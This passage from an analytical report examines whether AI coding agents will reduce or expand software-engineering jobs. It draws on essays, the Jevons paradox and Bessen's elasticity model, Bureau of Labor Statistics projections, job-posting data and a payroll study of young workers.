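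They also have evidence that supervising agents is real work. Willison has said it leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. In SWE-chat, a dataset of sessions that open-source developers chose to share, only 44% of the agents' code survived into the developers' commits. When developers let an agent work without supervising it or reviewing its code, the commits introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of commits written by people alone. Developers asked agents to explain existing code more often than to write new code (19% of requests versus 13%). Naur might have taken this to mean that people still need a theory of their programs, though it also suggests that agents can help them build one from the code.

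By July, Narayanan was illustrating the argument with two hamburgers, in which the patty stood for execution and the buns for deciding and delivering. Fortune (2026) describes a slide on which AI has shrunk the patty to a sliver while the buns have grown. The product chief of Yahoo Finance told the magazine's writer, "It's totally that." The essay a month earlier had claimed more modestly that AI left deciding and delivering largely unchanged.

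The argument about deciding covers where human decisions will move, but not how many people will be needed to make them. If AI decides the wording of a button, the layout of the page and which of two features to build first, people may be left deciding which customers to serve, and a company does not need a hundred engineers for that. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that software keeps getting more complex, so the process has no limit. But more complex software creates work for people only if AI can't handle the added complexity.

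Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that limits on AI's capability don't explain why the outer layers resist it. But in their argument about delivery, the immediate reason for not shipping unread code is that AI is unreliable, which is a limit on its capability. If AI became reliable, only their appeal to norms and law would still hold, and that depends on a choice that companies and governments have yet to make.

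### Ng and Ball on product work

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and now builds start-ups, reached a similar view from working with his own teams. In *Building Faster with AI*, a 2025 talk to founders, he said the new bottleneck was product management, the work of deciding what to build and getting feedback from users. Companies had typically employed one product manager for every four or more engineers, but one of his teams had just proposed two product managers for each engineer. Ng said he did not know whether this was a good idea, but he took it as a sign of where things were going.

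Ng has illustrated the change with a prototype that used to take three weeks to build and another week to get users' reactions. If building now takes a day, the whole cycle falls from 20 working days to six, and the wait for users grows from a quarter of the cycle to five sixths. Ng works mostly with start-ups, which make many prototypes and have little existing code to maintain, so the bottleneck may appear there first.

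Thorsten Ball, a co-founder of the coding-agent company Amp Code, agrees about product work but expects people to stop reading code. In *What I believe about the future of software development*, Ball (2026) predicts that people will soon be unable to find a fault in a model's code in any reasonable time, and that they will review how a system fits together instead of reading it line by line. He thinks knowing how to solve a business problem with software, when to ship it and how to get feedback will matter more than ever. He also expects the division between product managers, designers and engineers to disappear, and thinks engineers who only pass tickets to agents will no longer be valuable.

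Ball exaggerated when he called code review "already dead". At the company that He and colleagues studied, people still reviewed most pull requests in spring 2026. Ball's only evidence was that models had written 900 lines of code for a small device, and the code compiled and ran perfectly the first time. A program that size has no fifteen-year history or paying customers. His only time estimates were that new software would take a generation to replace the old and that some people would still have jobs writing code in ten years.

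He predicts that most bugs will be "you asked for the wrong thing" bugs. This could happen without anyone getting worse at asking. Suppose a team has 100 bugs, 80 from faulty code and 20 from faulty requests. If AI removes nine tenths of the coding bugs, eight coding bugs remain, and the 20 from faulty requests make up 71% of the total.

### The case that models can learn judgment

People who expect AI to take over requirements and product judgment can point out that it has started to. Some coding agents can ask questions before they write code, and some tools draft a specification first. Amazon's Kiro, previewed in 2025, turns a short request into a list of requirements with conditions for meeting each one, then a design, then a list of tasks. An agent with access to a shop's website can show two designs to different customers and compare the sales.

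Experiments on requirements suggest that models are better at asking questions than at noticing when they need to. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) removed important details from the problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and let agents question a simulated user who had the full description. Asking questions raised the agents' success by up to 74% over working from the vague description alone, but most models were poor at telling complete requests from incomplete ones. Korn and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot called LLMREI to interview people about the software they want. In 33 simulated interviews, it made about as many mistakes as human interviewers and uncovered a large portion of the requirements.

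Both experiments used models that are now old, so current ones may do better. The experiments were also easier than real requirements work in one respect, because somebody already knew the answer. A real customer may not know what she wants, as Brooks argued, or may not realise that something matters.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark from outside software, shows this difficulty. It tests agents on 50 realistic tax jobs with incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but didn't mention that she would lose it if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. A good accountant would have told her without being asked. Surge AI sells training data to AI companies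 and benefits from showing that models need more of it, but the omission is easy to recognise as a failure of judgment.

These results don't show that AI can't be trained in judgment. The practical obstacle is that a product decision can take months to score, while a program's tests can finish in seconds. Suppose 100,000 customers a month start checkout at an online shop and 60% finish. By a standard rule of thumb, testing whether a new design raises that rate by *d* requires 16 × 0.6 × 0.4/*d*² customers in each of two groups. Detecting a rise of two percentage points therefore takes about 19,000 customers in total, or six days, and detecting a rise of half a point takes about 307,000, or three months.

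That obstacle is much smaller for the largest companies. A site with 100 million checkouts a month could detect the half-point change in a little over two hours. Such a company could train a model on the results of thousands of experiments, although the model would learn most about whatever is easy to count, such as sales this week. Measuring whether customers still trust the shop in three years would remain slow and expensive.

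### METR's judgment tasks

The most direct recent evidence on judgment comes from the November report by Kinniment and colleagues, in which models fell short on two tasks: designing tests of AI for METR's own research and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

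Designing a test for METR is fairly similar to product work, because the model has to work out what a demanding user needs and propose something worth building. But the users were specialists in a small field, and a model that can't satisfy them might still design a good feature for a shop. Scoring philosophical arguments is less like product work, since it involves no customers, budget or existing system.

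These results are also a weak basis for a forecast. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that METR had few judgment tasks and mostly estimated how long people would take to do them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. Still, the improvement in one year is a reason not to assume the current failures are permanent.

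Other tests show a similar contrast. METR (2026) reported in June that agents were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, a finding based partly on eight open-ended tasks. On a benchmark called MirrorCode, agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take people weeks. The original program's behaviour served as a complete specification, so agents had almost nothing to decide about what to build.

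An experiment by Epoch AI suggests that automatic scoring isn't always enough for AI to replace human judgment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The agents could test their ideas automatically and spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but they had trouble coming up with good ideas. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. So far, the comparison covers only one human invention.

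### "Make checkout faster"

Suppose the owner of the online shop tells an agent to "make checkout faster". She might mean that the page loads slowly on her phone, and a purely technical fix would satisfy everyone. Or she might mean that customers have to go through too many steps. The shop could cut two of them: an identity check that catches stolen cards and a page inviting customers to join the newsletter.

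In an example with invented figures, cutting both steps raises the share of customers who finish from 60% to 62%. The shop gets 2,000 more orders a month at $10 profit each, a gain of $20,000. It also loses $13,500 a month to stolen cards, which leaves $6,500, and it gains 3,000 fewer newsletter subscribers. The marketing manager values a subscriber at $4, which would turn the gain into a $5,500 loss, but at $1 the shop would still come out $3,500 ahead. Cutting both steps is profitable only if a subscriber is worth less than about $2.17, and nobody has measured the true value.

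| What has to happen | Can an agent do it? | What the shop has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what "faster" means | Yes, if it notices the ambiguity | Someone who knows or can decide |
| Find where customers give up | Yes | Access to sales data |
| Realise that other staff will object | Sometimes | Records of past disputes, or permission to ask people |
| Estimate what a subscriber is worth | Partly | Months of data on what subscribers buy |
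| Choose between sales and the newsletter | It can recommend | Authority to overrule the marketing manager |
| Answer for the extra fraud | No | A person or company that the law can hold liable |

Better models would help most with noticing the ambiguity, anticipating objections and estimating a subscriber's value. Even a model that did all of these perfectly would lack the authority to overrule the marketing manager, but so would most human engineers, who would take the question to the owner. So the need for authority is a good reason to expect the shop to keep an owner, but a much weaker reason to expect it to keep its engineers.

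A company can also grant an agent authority. The owner could let it make any change that costs less than $1,000 a month and is easy to reverse, just as she might give a new employee a spending limit. She would probably raise the limit if the agent's decisions turned out well.

Accountability is harder to hand over because, as Ewerlöf pointed out, nobody can fine or imprison an AI. But the law can hold a company liable without requiring a person to check everything its software does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, even though no employee had approved the chatbot's answer. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Accountability protects more jobs where regulators require a named person to approve each change,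 as they could for medical devices.

How many people are needed for accountability depends on how much each can supervise. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, the crane operator keeps a job, but one crane does the lifting of many labourers. The elevator operator's job, which their essay also mentions, is a less comforting precedent. Of 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, it was the only one that automation eliminated. Elevator operators also controlled a machine that did the lifting, but passengers eventually accepted pressing the button themselves.

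The people who keep product judgment may not be engineers. If agents can build whatever a knowledgeable person describes, a lawyer might make better legal software than an engineer who knows little law. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely, because people had similar hopes for the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and learning the syntax turned out not to be the real barrier. They think the barrier is having enough skilled judgment to make good decisions and take responsibility for them. But they acknowledge that the distinction between engineers and experts in other fields may become a matter of terminology, since the new work will combine software skills with knowledge of a field. They leave open whether today's engineers will adapt to it best.

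## Whether cheaper software raises demand for engineers

If people still do part of the work, the number of engineers needed depends on how much more software customers want once it costs less. Many optimists expect demand to grow so much that employers will need more engineers, and they call this the Jevons paradox. Newport writes in *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox* that if one programmer can do the work of five, companies could fire 80% of their programmers, but software would also become much cheaper to make, so demand for programmers might grow.

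### What Jevons found about coal

The English economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question* in 1865, when people feared Britain would run out of coal. Many hoped more efficient engines and furnaces would make it last longer, but Jevons called this "wholly a confusion of ideas". A furnace that burned less coal made iron cheaper, so customers bought more iron, and investors built so many new furnaces that the iron industry burned more coal than before.

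His best example was Scottish iron. Ironmakers had cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third, yet their total coal consumption grew tenfold, so they must have been making more than thirty times as much iron. Efficiency was surely not the only cause of this growth, since companies were also building railways across Britain.

Jevons's paradox is about the total use of an input. In his example, the input is coal and the product is iron. With AI, the input is engineers' labour and the product is software, so engineering jobs increase only if the amount of software grows faster than the labour needed for each piece of it falls. Jevons himself made the comparison with labour. He thought that new machinery put people out of work "for the moment" but eventually created more jobs, and that sewing machines had often raised seamstresses' wages.

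Two less famous passages limit the analogy. Jevons made an exception for household fires, which burned about a third of the coal, because he thought most of any coal saved there would be left for later generations. In the next chapter, he described how steam had affected competing sources of power. When windmills burned down or wore out, millers moved the work to steam mills instead of rebuilding them. By 1856 steam supplied 85% of the power in British textile factories, and water supplied the rest. People used far more mechanical power as it became cheaper, but they used fewer windmills. Engineers could turn out to be like coal, which every steam engine still needed, or like windmills, which steam engines replaced.

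### The condition for more jobs

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen derives the condition for jobs to increase. Let *L* be the number of engineers, *A* the amount of software each one produces, *w* their pay, *p* the price of a unit of software and D(*p*) the amount people buy at that price.

1. Engineers produce *A* × *L* units, and customers buy them all, so *L* = D(*p*)/*A*.
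2. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of the labour, so *p* = *w*/*A*.
3. Suppose the price elasticity of demand is a constant, *e*, meaning that purchases rise by about *e* percent when the price falls by one percent. Then D(*p*) = *kp*^(−*e*), where *k* is a constant.
4. Putting these together gives *L* = *kw*^(−*e*) × *A*^(*e* − 1).

If pay stays the same, employment is therefore proportional to *A*^(*e* − 1). As productivity grows, employment rises if *e* is above 1 and falls if *e* is below 1.

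Suppose AI doubles each engineer's output and halves the price of software. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, customers buy 2.83 times as much software. Since each engineer produces twice as much, employment rises by 41%. If the elasticity is 0.5, customers buy only 1.41 times as much and employment falls by 29%. In Newport's example, companies would need to fire the full 80% only if the elasticity were zero, meaning that customers bought no extra software.

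### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that prices fall in step with productivity, but engineers' pay is only part of the price of software. Customers also pay for sales staff, support, servers and profit. If engineering makes up 40% of the price, doubling engineers' productivity cuts the price by only 20%. With an elasticity of 1.5, purchases then rise by 40%, but each engineer produces twice as much, so employment falls by 30%. The elasticity would have to be above about 3.1 to keep employment from falling. A vendor with few competitors might not cut its price at all. A lower elasticity would be enough for software that a company builds for its own use, because engineering is probably a larger share of the cost.

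The formula also holds pay constant. If competition for engineers raises their pay, software prices fall less and fewer new jobs appear. The formula also leaves out everything else that affects demand, such as recessions, rising incomes and new devices.

Most importantly, the formula assumes that every piece of software needs some engineers' labour. With an elasticity of 1.5, it predicts that a thousandfold rise in productivity would create 32 times as many jobs for engineers, even though each piece of software would need almost none of their time. If AI does all the work, no engineers are needed, however much software people want. Bessen explicitly excludes this case from his model.

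Jobs could disappear suddenly at that point. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that a firm gains much more from automating the last task in a job than from automating one task out of twenty, because only the last one lets it stop paying the worker. A reader of the essay inferred that such workers would become more and more valuable until they were suddenly no longer needed. If that is right, years of growth in developer jobs would be weak evidence about what happens once AI can do every task in them. Imas is more worried about truck drivers, whose job consists mostly of one task, than about people whose jobs combine many.

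### Cloth, steel and cars

Elasticity also changes as products get cheaper. Bessen found that employment in the American cotton, steel and car industries rose for decades while productivity grew quickly, then fell while productivity kept growing. During the nineteenth century, hourly output of cotton cloth per worker rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Makers of cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 in 2011. Trade caused some of the later losses.

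He attributes this to people valuing some uses of a product more than others. Someone will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but will buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. While the price is high, each cut makes many new uses affordable. Eventually people have nearly all the cloth they want, and further price cuts hardly increase sales. The table gives his estimates of elasticity near the beginning and end of each industry's data, and the change in jobs that the formula implies for each 1% rise in productivity.

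| Industry | Early elasticity | Implied change in jobs | Late elasticity | Implied change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | +1.1% | 0.02 (1995) | −1.0% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | +2.5% | 0.16 (1982) | −0.8% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | +5.8% | 0.15 (2007) | −0.9% |

Bessen calls these estimates "very rough", and they depend on an assumption about how widely people's valuations vary. His model fits the data closely, but many smooth curves would fit a century of steady growth. The general pattern is more reliable than his estimates because it appears directly in the employment figures.

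If software followed the same pattern, the effect on demand for engineers would depend heavily on the size of the productivity gain. The table compares an elasticity that stays at 2 with one that is 2 today but falls in proportion to the price, as it does under one of the simple demand curves Bessen considers.

| Productivity | Falling elasticity | Jobs if elasticity falls (today = 100) | Jobs if elasticity stays at 2 |
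|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.33 | 130 | 150 |
| 2x | 1 | 136 | 200 |
| 5x | 0.4 | 99 | 500 |
| 10x | 0.2 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 20x | 0.1 | 33 | 2,000 |

A forecast that AI creates engineering jobs could therefore be right when AI makes engineers 50% more productive and wrong when it makes them ten times as productive. New kinds of software could keep the elasticity of demand high for longer by adding uses that nobody is counting today.

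### How elastic is demand for software?

The evidence on whether cheaper software raises demand for engineers is weak. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), a paper on AI and software, calls it an empirical question whether lower costs will expand demand disproportionately. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), a study of AI and young workers, notes that the effect of productivity on employment depends partly on how much demand grows when costs fall.

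In his March 2026 report on developers' jobs, Bessen found American software output, adjusted for price changes, had grown by about 9.3% a year. Output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, or a little over 4% a year. If falling prices caused all the growth in output, and prices fell in step with productivity, the price elasticity of demand would be slightly above 2.

That figure is almost certainly too high, because smartphones, cloud computing and rising incomes also increased demand. If they account for half the growth, the elasticity is about 1.1, barely enough to create jobs. Productivity here is output per developer, so output grows faster than productivity whenever the number of developers grows. Bessen treats the faster growth in output as the reason employment rose, but the two are largely the same fact. The faster growth therefore can't show how customers would respond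 to a much larger fall in price.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, have better evidence about cause and effect, though only inside large firms. They studied 5,414 multinational companies that were already GitHub customers when its Copilot assistant went on sale to businesses in January 2023. Each company reviewed its GitHub contract on a schedule set before Copilot existed, and those with earlier reviews tended to adopt Copilot sooner. Comparing companies by review date therefore separates the effect of Copilot from that of being a fast-growing company that likes new tools.

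After a year, Copilot had cut quarterly technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people to 39, at companies that adopted it because of their review. It had no detectable effect on departures or on the total number of technical staff. This counts against the growth forecast, because these companies would have hired more people if cheaper code had led them to start enough new projects. But a year is a short time to plan new products, and the versions of Copilot studied mainly completed code and answered questions. The study also can't measure jobs at start-ups or at companies that had never employed developers.

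Consumers may be the hardest customers to persuade to use more software. Demirer and colleagues found that downloads did not rise to match the surge in new apps, perhaps because people have limited time to use apps and many were already free.

### Forecasts of growth and decline

Forecasters applied the coal analogy to AI well before coding agents spread. In July 2024, Willison suggested in *Jevons paradox* that cheaper code could massively increase demand for custom software, and therefore for engineers, though he called this only "one possibility". Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, was more confident in *Jevons Paradox for Knowledge Work*, which PPC Land's *Why AI might create more marketing jobs not fewer* dates to 26 December 2025. In a passage that Willison quoted, Levie predicted that most future AI use would go to work that nobody does today, including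 "software projects that wouldn't have been started".

In spring 2026 Levie argued that engineers had clustered in technology companies because software projects cost too much for anyone else, according to O'Reilly's *The World Needs More Software Engineers* (2026). He said that if agents make an engineer two to ten times as productive, many more projects will become worthwhile, and engineers will work on automation for marketing, legal and accounting departments. O'Reilly agreed but cautioned that the net effect on employment was not yet clear. Levie gave no number of jobs and no date. If elasticity falls as in the example above, jobs grow by 36% at one end of his productivity range and shrink by 40% at the other.

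Osmani argues from history in *The Efficiency Paradox*, pointing out that people expected each new layer of programming tools, from early languages to frameworks, to reduce the need for developers. Bessen thought in March 2026 that mass unemployment among developers was unlikely soon, because people were still needed to design products and check that they worked. He said this could change if customers stopped wanting new or better software, or if AI could make it without any human labour. In June, Narayanan and Kapoor were cautiously optimistic about demand for software engineering but warned that individual careers might be unstable.

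In *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, Schmidt (2026) forecast more software but fewer developers. He wrote in April that companies are short of good ideas, not developers, and that AI raises developers' output faster than demand for their work is growing. Both arguments imply that the elasticity is below 1. He also expects most of the new software to come from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers, who never employed developers and never will. In that case, demand for software could be very elastic without creating any jobs for engineers.

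Schmidt and Levie disagree about whether companies have useful software projects left to build. Each may be right about some employers. A technology company that has hired hundreds of engineers has probably built most of its best ideas already, while a hospital with clumsy paper forms may have a long list of projects it could never afford.

Some executives have acted as if they expect demand for engineers to fall. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey announced 4,000 job cuts at the payments company Block, saying that AI made "smaller and flatter teams" possible, and in April Snap's chief executive mainly cited AI when he cut about 1,000 jobs. Such cuts imply that the company does not expect to want enough extra software to keep all its staff busy. Narayanan and Kapoor think financial trouble explains the cuts better. Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic, and an activist investor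 was pressing Snap to cut costs. They also cite a survey of over 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made them because of AI they were already using.

Amodei's final milestone is a 90% fall in demand for engineers. If AI made engineers 20 times as productive, a fall that large would require the elasticity of demand for software to be only about 0.23. He doesn't have to assume demand is that weak, though, because he expects AI to do all of today's engineering tasks before demand for engineers falls that far. His forecast then depends on whether people find new tasks, which the elasticity doesn't measure.

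### Customers who build their own software

Schmidt's restaurant owners are part of a wider change. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) ask when an organisation should use coding agents to make a tool instead of buying one. Buying means paying for a subscription and doing the work of setting up and managing the product. Building means producing and checking the initial code, moving to the new tool, hosting and maintaining it, and bearing the expected cost of failures.

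Suppose a company pays $600 a month for a screen recorder, or $21,600 over three years. A simple replacement might cost $6,000 to build, test and introduce, and $300 a month to run and maintain. Expected losses from failures add $2,000. The three-year total is $18,800, so the company should build it. If upkeep costs $400 a month, the total rises to $22,400 and the company should keep its subscription. Agents that write code for free would change few such decisions if the code were still expensive to maintain.

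The evidence that customers are replacing purchased software with their own is mixed. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because its staff could build what they needed with coding agents. But among 13,338 developers who build software in-house, only 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors. Most were writing small scripts or tools for their own team. Packaged software's share of American software investment rose from 46.3% in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while the share that companies built for themselves fell slightly. Those national figures value in-house software by developers' pay, so they don't count any extra software that the same staff produce with AI.

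The Craft suite, an open-source project to recreate Photoshop, Word, Excel and nine other products, reached 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. The typical application was only 50% ready for real work, according to the project's own roadmaps, which leaves a great deal of testing and repair. Malo and colleagues expect developers to be useful for that kind of work, as well as for connecting systems and setting the standards that software must meet, but they think agents may eventually do more of this work too.

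Customers who build their own software could create more engineering work than they remove, because a vendor spreads its engineers' work over many buyers. If a vendor with 20 engineers and 2,000 customers loses 200 customers and shrinks in proportion, two engineers lose their jobs. If each of those 200 customers then spends two hours a week maintaining its own version, that adds 400 hours of work a week, or ten full-time jobs. Total engineering work rises as long as each of them spends more than 24 minutes a week.

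Engineers may not get that work. Two hours of upkeep a week doesn't justify hiring an engineer, so a small firm would probably leave it to an agent and whichever employee asked for the tool. A large company with fifty such tools would have enough work for two or three engineers, and these are the jobs Levie expects outside the technology industry. To find out which case is more common, Malo and colleagues suggest that researchers use surveys in 2028 to check whether more in-house builders are replacing vendors, and record how much technical help each tool needed.

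## Developer employment from 2022 to 2026 compared with the forecasts

In economic theory, cheaper software could either create or destroy engineering jobs, so the dispute has to be settled with employment data. The United States has more developers than it did when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But employers advertise far fewer developer openings than in 2022 and have cut back on hiring young people for the kinds of jobs that AI can do. Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused.

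### Six official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a ten-year projection every year. The table shows the six editions since 2021. The first counted developers and software testers together.

| Edition | Published | Developers at the start | Projected change, developers | Projected change, programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–30 | 2021 | 1,847,900 (with testers) | +22% (with testers) | −10% |
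| 2021–31 | 2022 | 1,425,900 | +26% | −10% |
| 2022–32 | 2023 | 1,594,500 | +26% | −11% |
| 2023–33 | 2024 | 1,692,100 | +18% | −10% |
| 2024–34 | 2025 | 1,693,800 | +16% | −6% |
| 2025–35 | 2026 | 1,717,800 | +10% | −7% |

In every edition, the Bureau projects that employment will grow for developers and decline for programmers, but the projected growth for developers has shrunk a great deal. This is partly because each edition starts from a higher number. The Bureau has also lowered the number of developers it expects by the end of the projection period, from 1,961,400 in 2034 in the 2024–34 edition, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, to 1,892,600 in 2035 in the newest.

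In its 2021–31 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast that the number of developers would grow by 370,600 over ten years. By 2025, four years in, it had grown by 291,900, or 79% of that total. Nearly all of that growth came by 2023, and the number of developers rose by only 1.5% over the next two years. The survey behind these counts pools three years of responses, so the counts are slow to reflect changes in employment.

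Starting from 2020 would make the growth look much weaker. The Bureau counted 1,847,900 developers and testers that year and 1,905,400 in 2025, a rise of 3%. But its count fell by about 226,000 from 2020 to 2021, during a hiring boom, so a change in its methods probably explains the drop.

Programmer employment has fallen faster than the Bureau projected. The Bureau counted 147,400 programmers in 2022 and projected an 11% fall over ten years, but the number had already fallen 18% by 2024. Its newest projection is a further 7.3% decline by 2035, according to Wagedex, which republishes the Bureau's figures.

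### How the Bureau allows for AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology advances at its historical pace and that the economy is at full employment in the last year of each projection. If AI doubled productivity in every industry, the bureau's method would show twice the output and the same number of jobs. The projections therefore can't show mass unemployment, whatever effect AI has, so they aren't evidence that it won't happen.

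The Bureau of Labor Statistics does adjust its projections for individual occupations. According to its slides, staff chose which occupations to research using published scores of how much AI could help with each occupation's tasks, and they expected generative AI to have "a mixed effect" on computer jobs. AI is one reason for the projected decline in programmers, but the Bureau also expects it to increase the need for developers, because companies will want more AI software.

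The Bureau of Labor Statistics deliberately keeps these adjustments small. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that staff considered agentic AI in their research but change a projection only when the evidence is convincing. *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) adds that technology has usually displaced workers more slowly than technologists expected.

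The Bureau's choice of vulnerable occupations has some early support. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Customer service representatives and some secretaries and salespeople lost the most.

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics also began sorting all occupations into four categories of exposure to AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines three measures of what AI could do in theory with two based on what people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for. The Bureau warns that high exposure does not mean employment will fall. The theoretical measures assume AI no better than that of mid-2023, before coding agents existed.

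### Forecasts of mass replacement and of growth

Few people who predicted mass replacement of developers gave a date. Emad Mostaque did, when he was head of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostaque, July 2023: most outsourced coders in India lose their jobs | July 2025 at the latest | Failed |
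| Mostaque, July 2023: no human programmers | 2028 | Open, very unlikely |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2022: 26% more developers | 2031 | Ahead of schedule, but growth has slowed |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open |
| Levie, December 2025 and spring 2026: cheaper software leads to many more projects and work for engineers outside technology companies | None | No deadline to score |
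| Amodei, February 2026: demand for software engineers falls by 90% | None | No deadline to score |

India was a good place to test Mostaque's first forecast, because its software companies do a lot of routine coding for foreign clients. Nasscom, the industry's trade association, put the technology workforce at about 5.4 million in the year to March 2023 and 5.8 million two years later. These figures include staff who don't write code, but the industry could hardly have grown if most of its coders had gone. It did slow down, and Tata Consultancy Services, the largest of these companies, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff.

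The period covered by Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs has more than three years left. US unemployment was 4.1% in August 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), so it would have to more than double to reach the low end of his forecast.

Unemployment among developers is harder to follow, since the Bureau's monthly headline figures don't separate them from other workers. A rate for the occupation would also miss many of the people this debate is about, because the household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job and so doesn't count a computer science graduate who has never had one as an unemployed developer. Figures by degree subject do include these graduates. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among recent computer science graduates at 6.1% in 2023, well above the national rate. That was two years before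 coding agents spread, so agents can't have been the original cause.

### Job postings since the 2022 peak

Vacancies for developers have swung much more than employment. The job site Indeed's index of US software postings is set to 100 for 1 February 2020. It was above 200 in 2022, a larger boom than in any other field, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). By 7 February 2025 it had fallen to 66 (FRED, *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*).

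Software postings have since recovered a little. Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research group, reports that they rose by almost 15% between late February 2025, when Claude Code came out, and June 2026, while postings across all occupations fell by 7%. In June 2026, software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. The index therefore rose from about 63 to 72.5, regaining less than a tenth of what it had lost since 2022.

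Indeed calls the timing of the rebound and Claude Code "a coincidence that cannot be ignored", but does not claim that one caused the other. Between May 2022 and May 2026, occupations more exposed to AI generally lost more postings, but over the last of those four years they generally gained more.

This supports the forecast of growth more than the forecast of replacement, but employers don't fill every job they post. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* cites research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs that they are less likely to fill. An AI label can also be misleading, because by April 2026 many engineering jobs would be expected to involve AI. More than 47% of software postings mentioned it that month, according to Fortune (2026).

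The software postings added in the year to May 2026 were hardly more senior than software postings overall, provided that Indeed defined seniority the same way in both of its figures. Senior jobs made up 71% of the rise, and Indeed concludes that employers mainly want experienced people. But senior jobs already made up 69.3% of all software postings in early 2026, compared with 14% of postings in all fields (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). If software postings grew by 14%, then senior postings grew by about 14% and the rest by about 13%. The rest includes mid-level jobs, so entry-level postings alone could have done worse. Across all occupations, entry-level postings fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026.

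Outside the United States, software's share of all job postings has been rising in most of the large developed economies that Indeed tracks. Germany and France are exceptions, and Germany's share was still falling in June 2026. Software vacancies can fall even when their share rises. For example, if total postings fall by 10% while software's share rises from 3% to 3.2%, software postings fall by 4%. This matters in Britain, where overall hiring demand in February 2026 was the lowest among the large European countries in an Indeed Hiring Lab chart.

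### Workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a paper that the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have updated several times since August 2025. They use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month.

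They ranked occupations by how far language models could help with their tasks and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

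The shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, measured the same way throughout. Successive versions of the study reported 13%, 16% and 19%, but these figures are not directly comparable, because the first two came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm and the third is a simple comparison.

Software development is one of several exposed occupations, including customer service. In the study's first version, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% between October 2022 and July 2025, according to Sivan. The gap across the exposed occupations as a whole remains when the economists exclude computer occupations and technology firms, so it isn't just a slump in technology.

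The gap came from slower hiring. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Both hiring and departures slowed across the economy after 2022, and slow hiring hurts young people looking for a first job the most.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect. To test several other explanations, they compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, adjusting for differences between the two groups. The comparison uses firms that have been in the data since 2018. The table shows how much more slowly employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew in the most exposed fifth.

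| Adjustment | Gap in growth since November 2022 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to higher interest rates | 17.8 |
| Whether people could do the job remotely | 17.3 |
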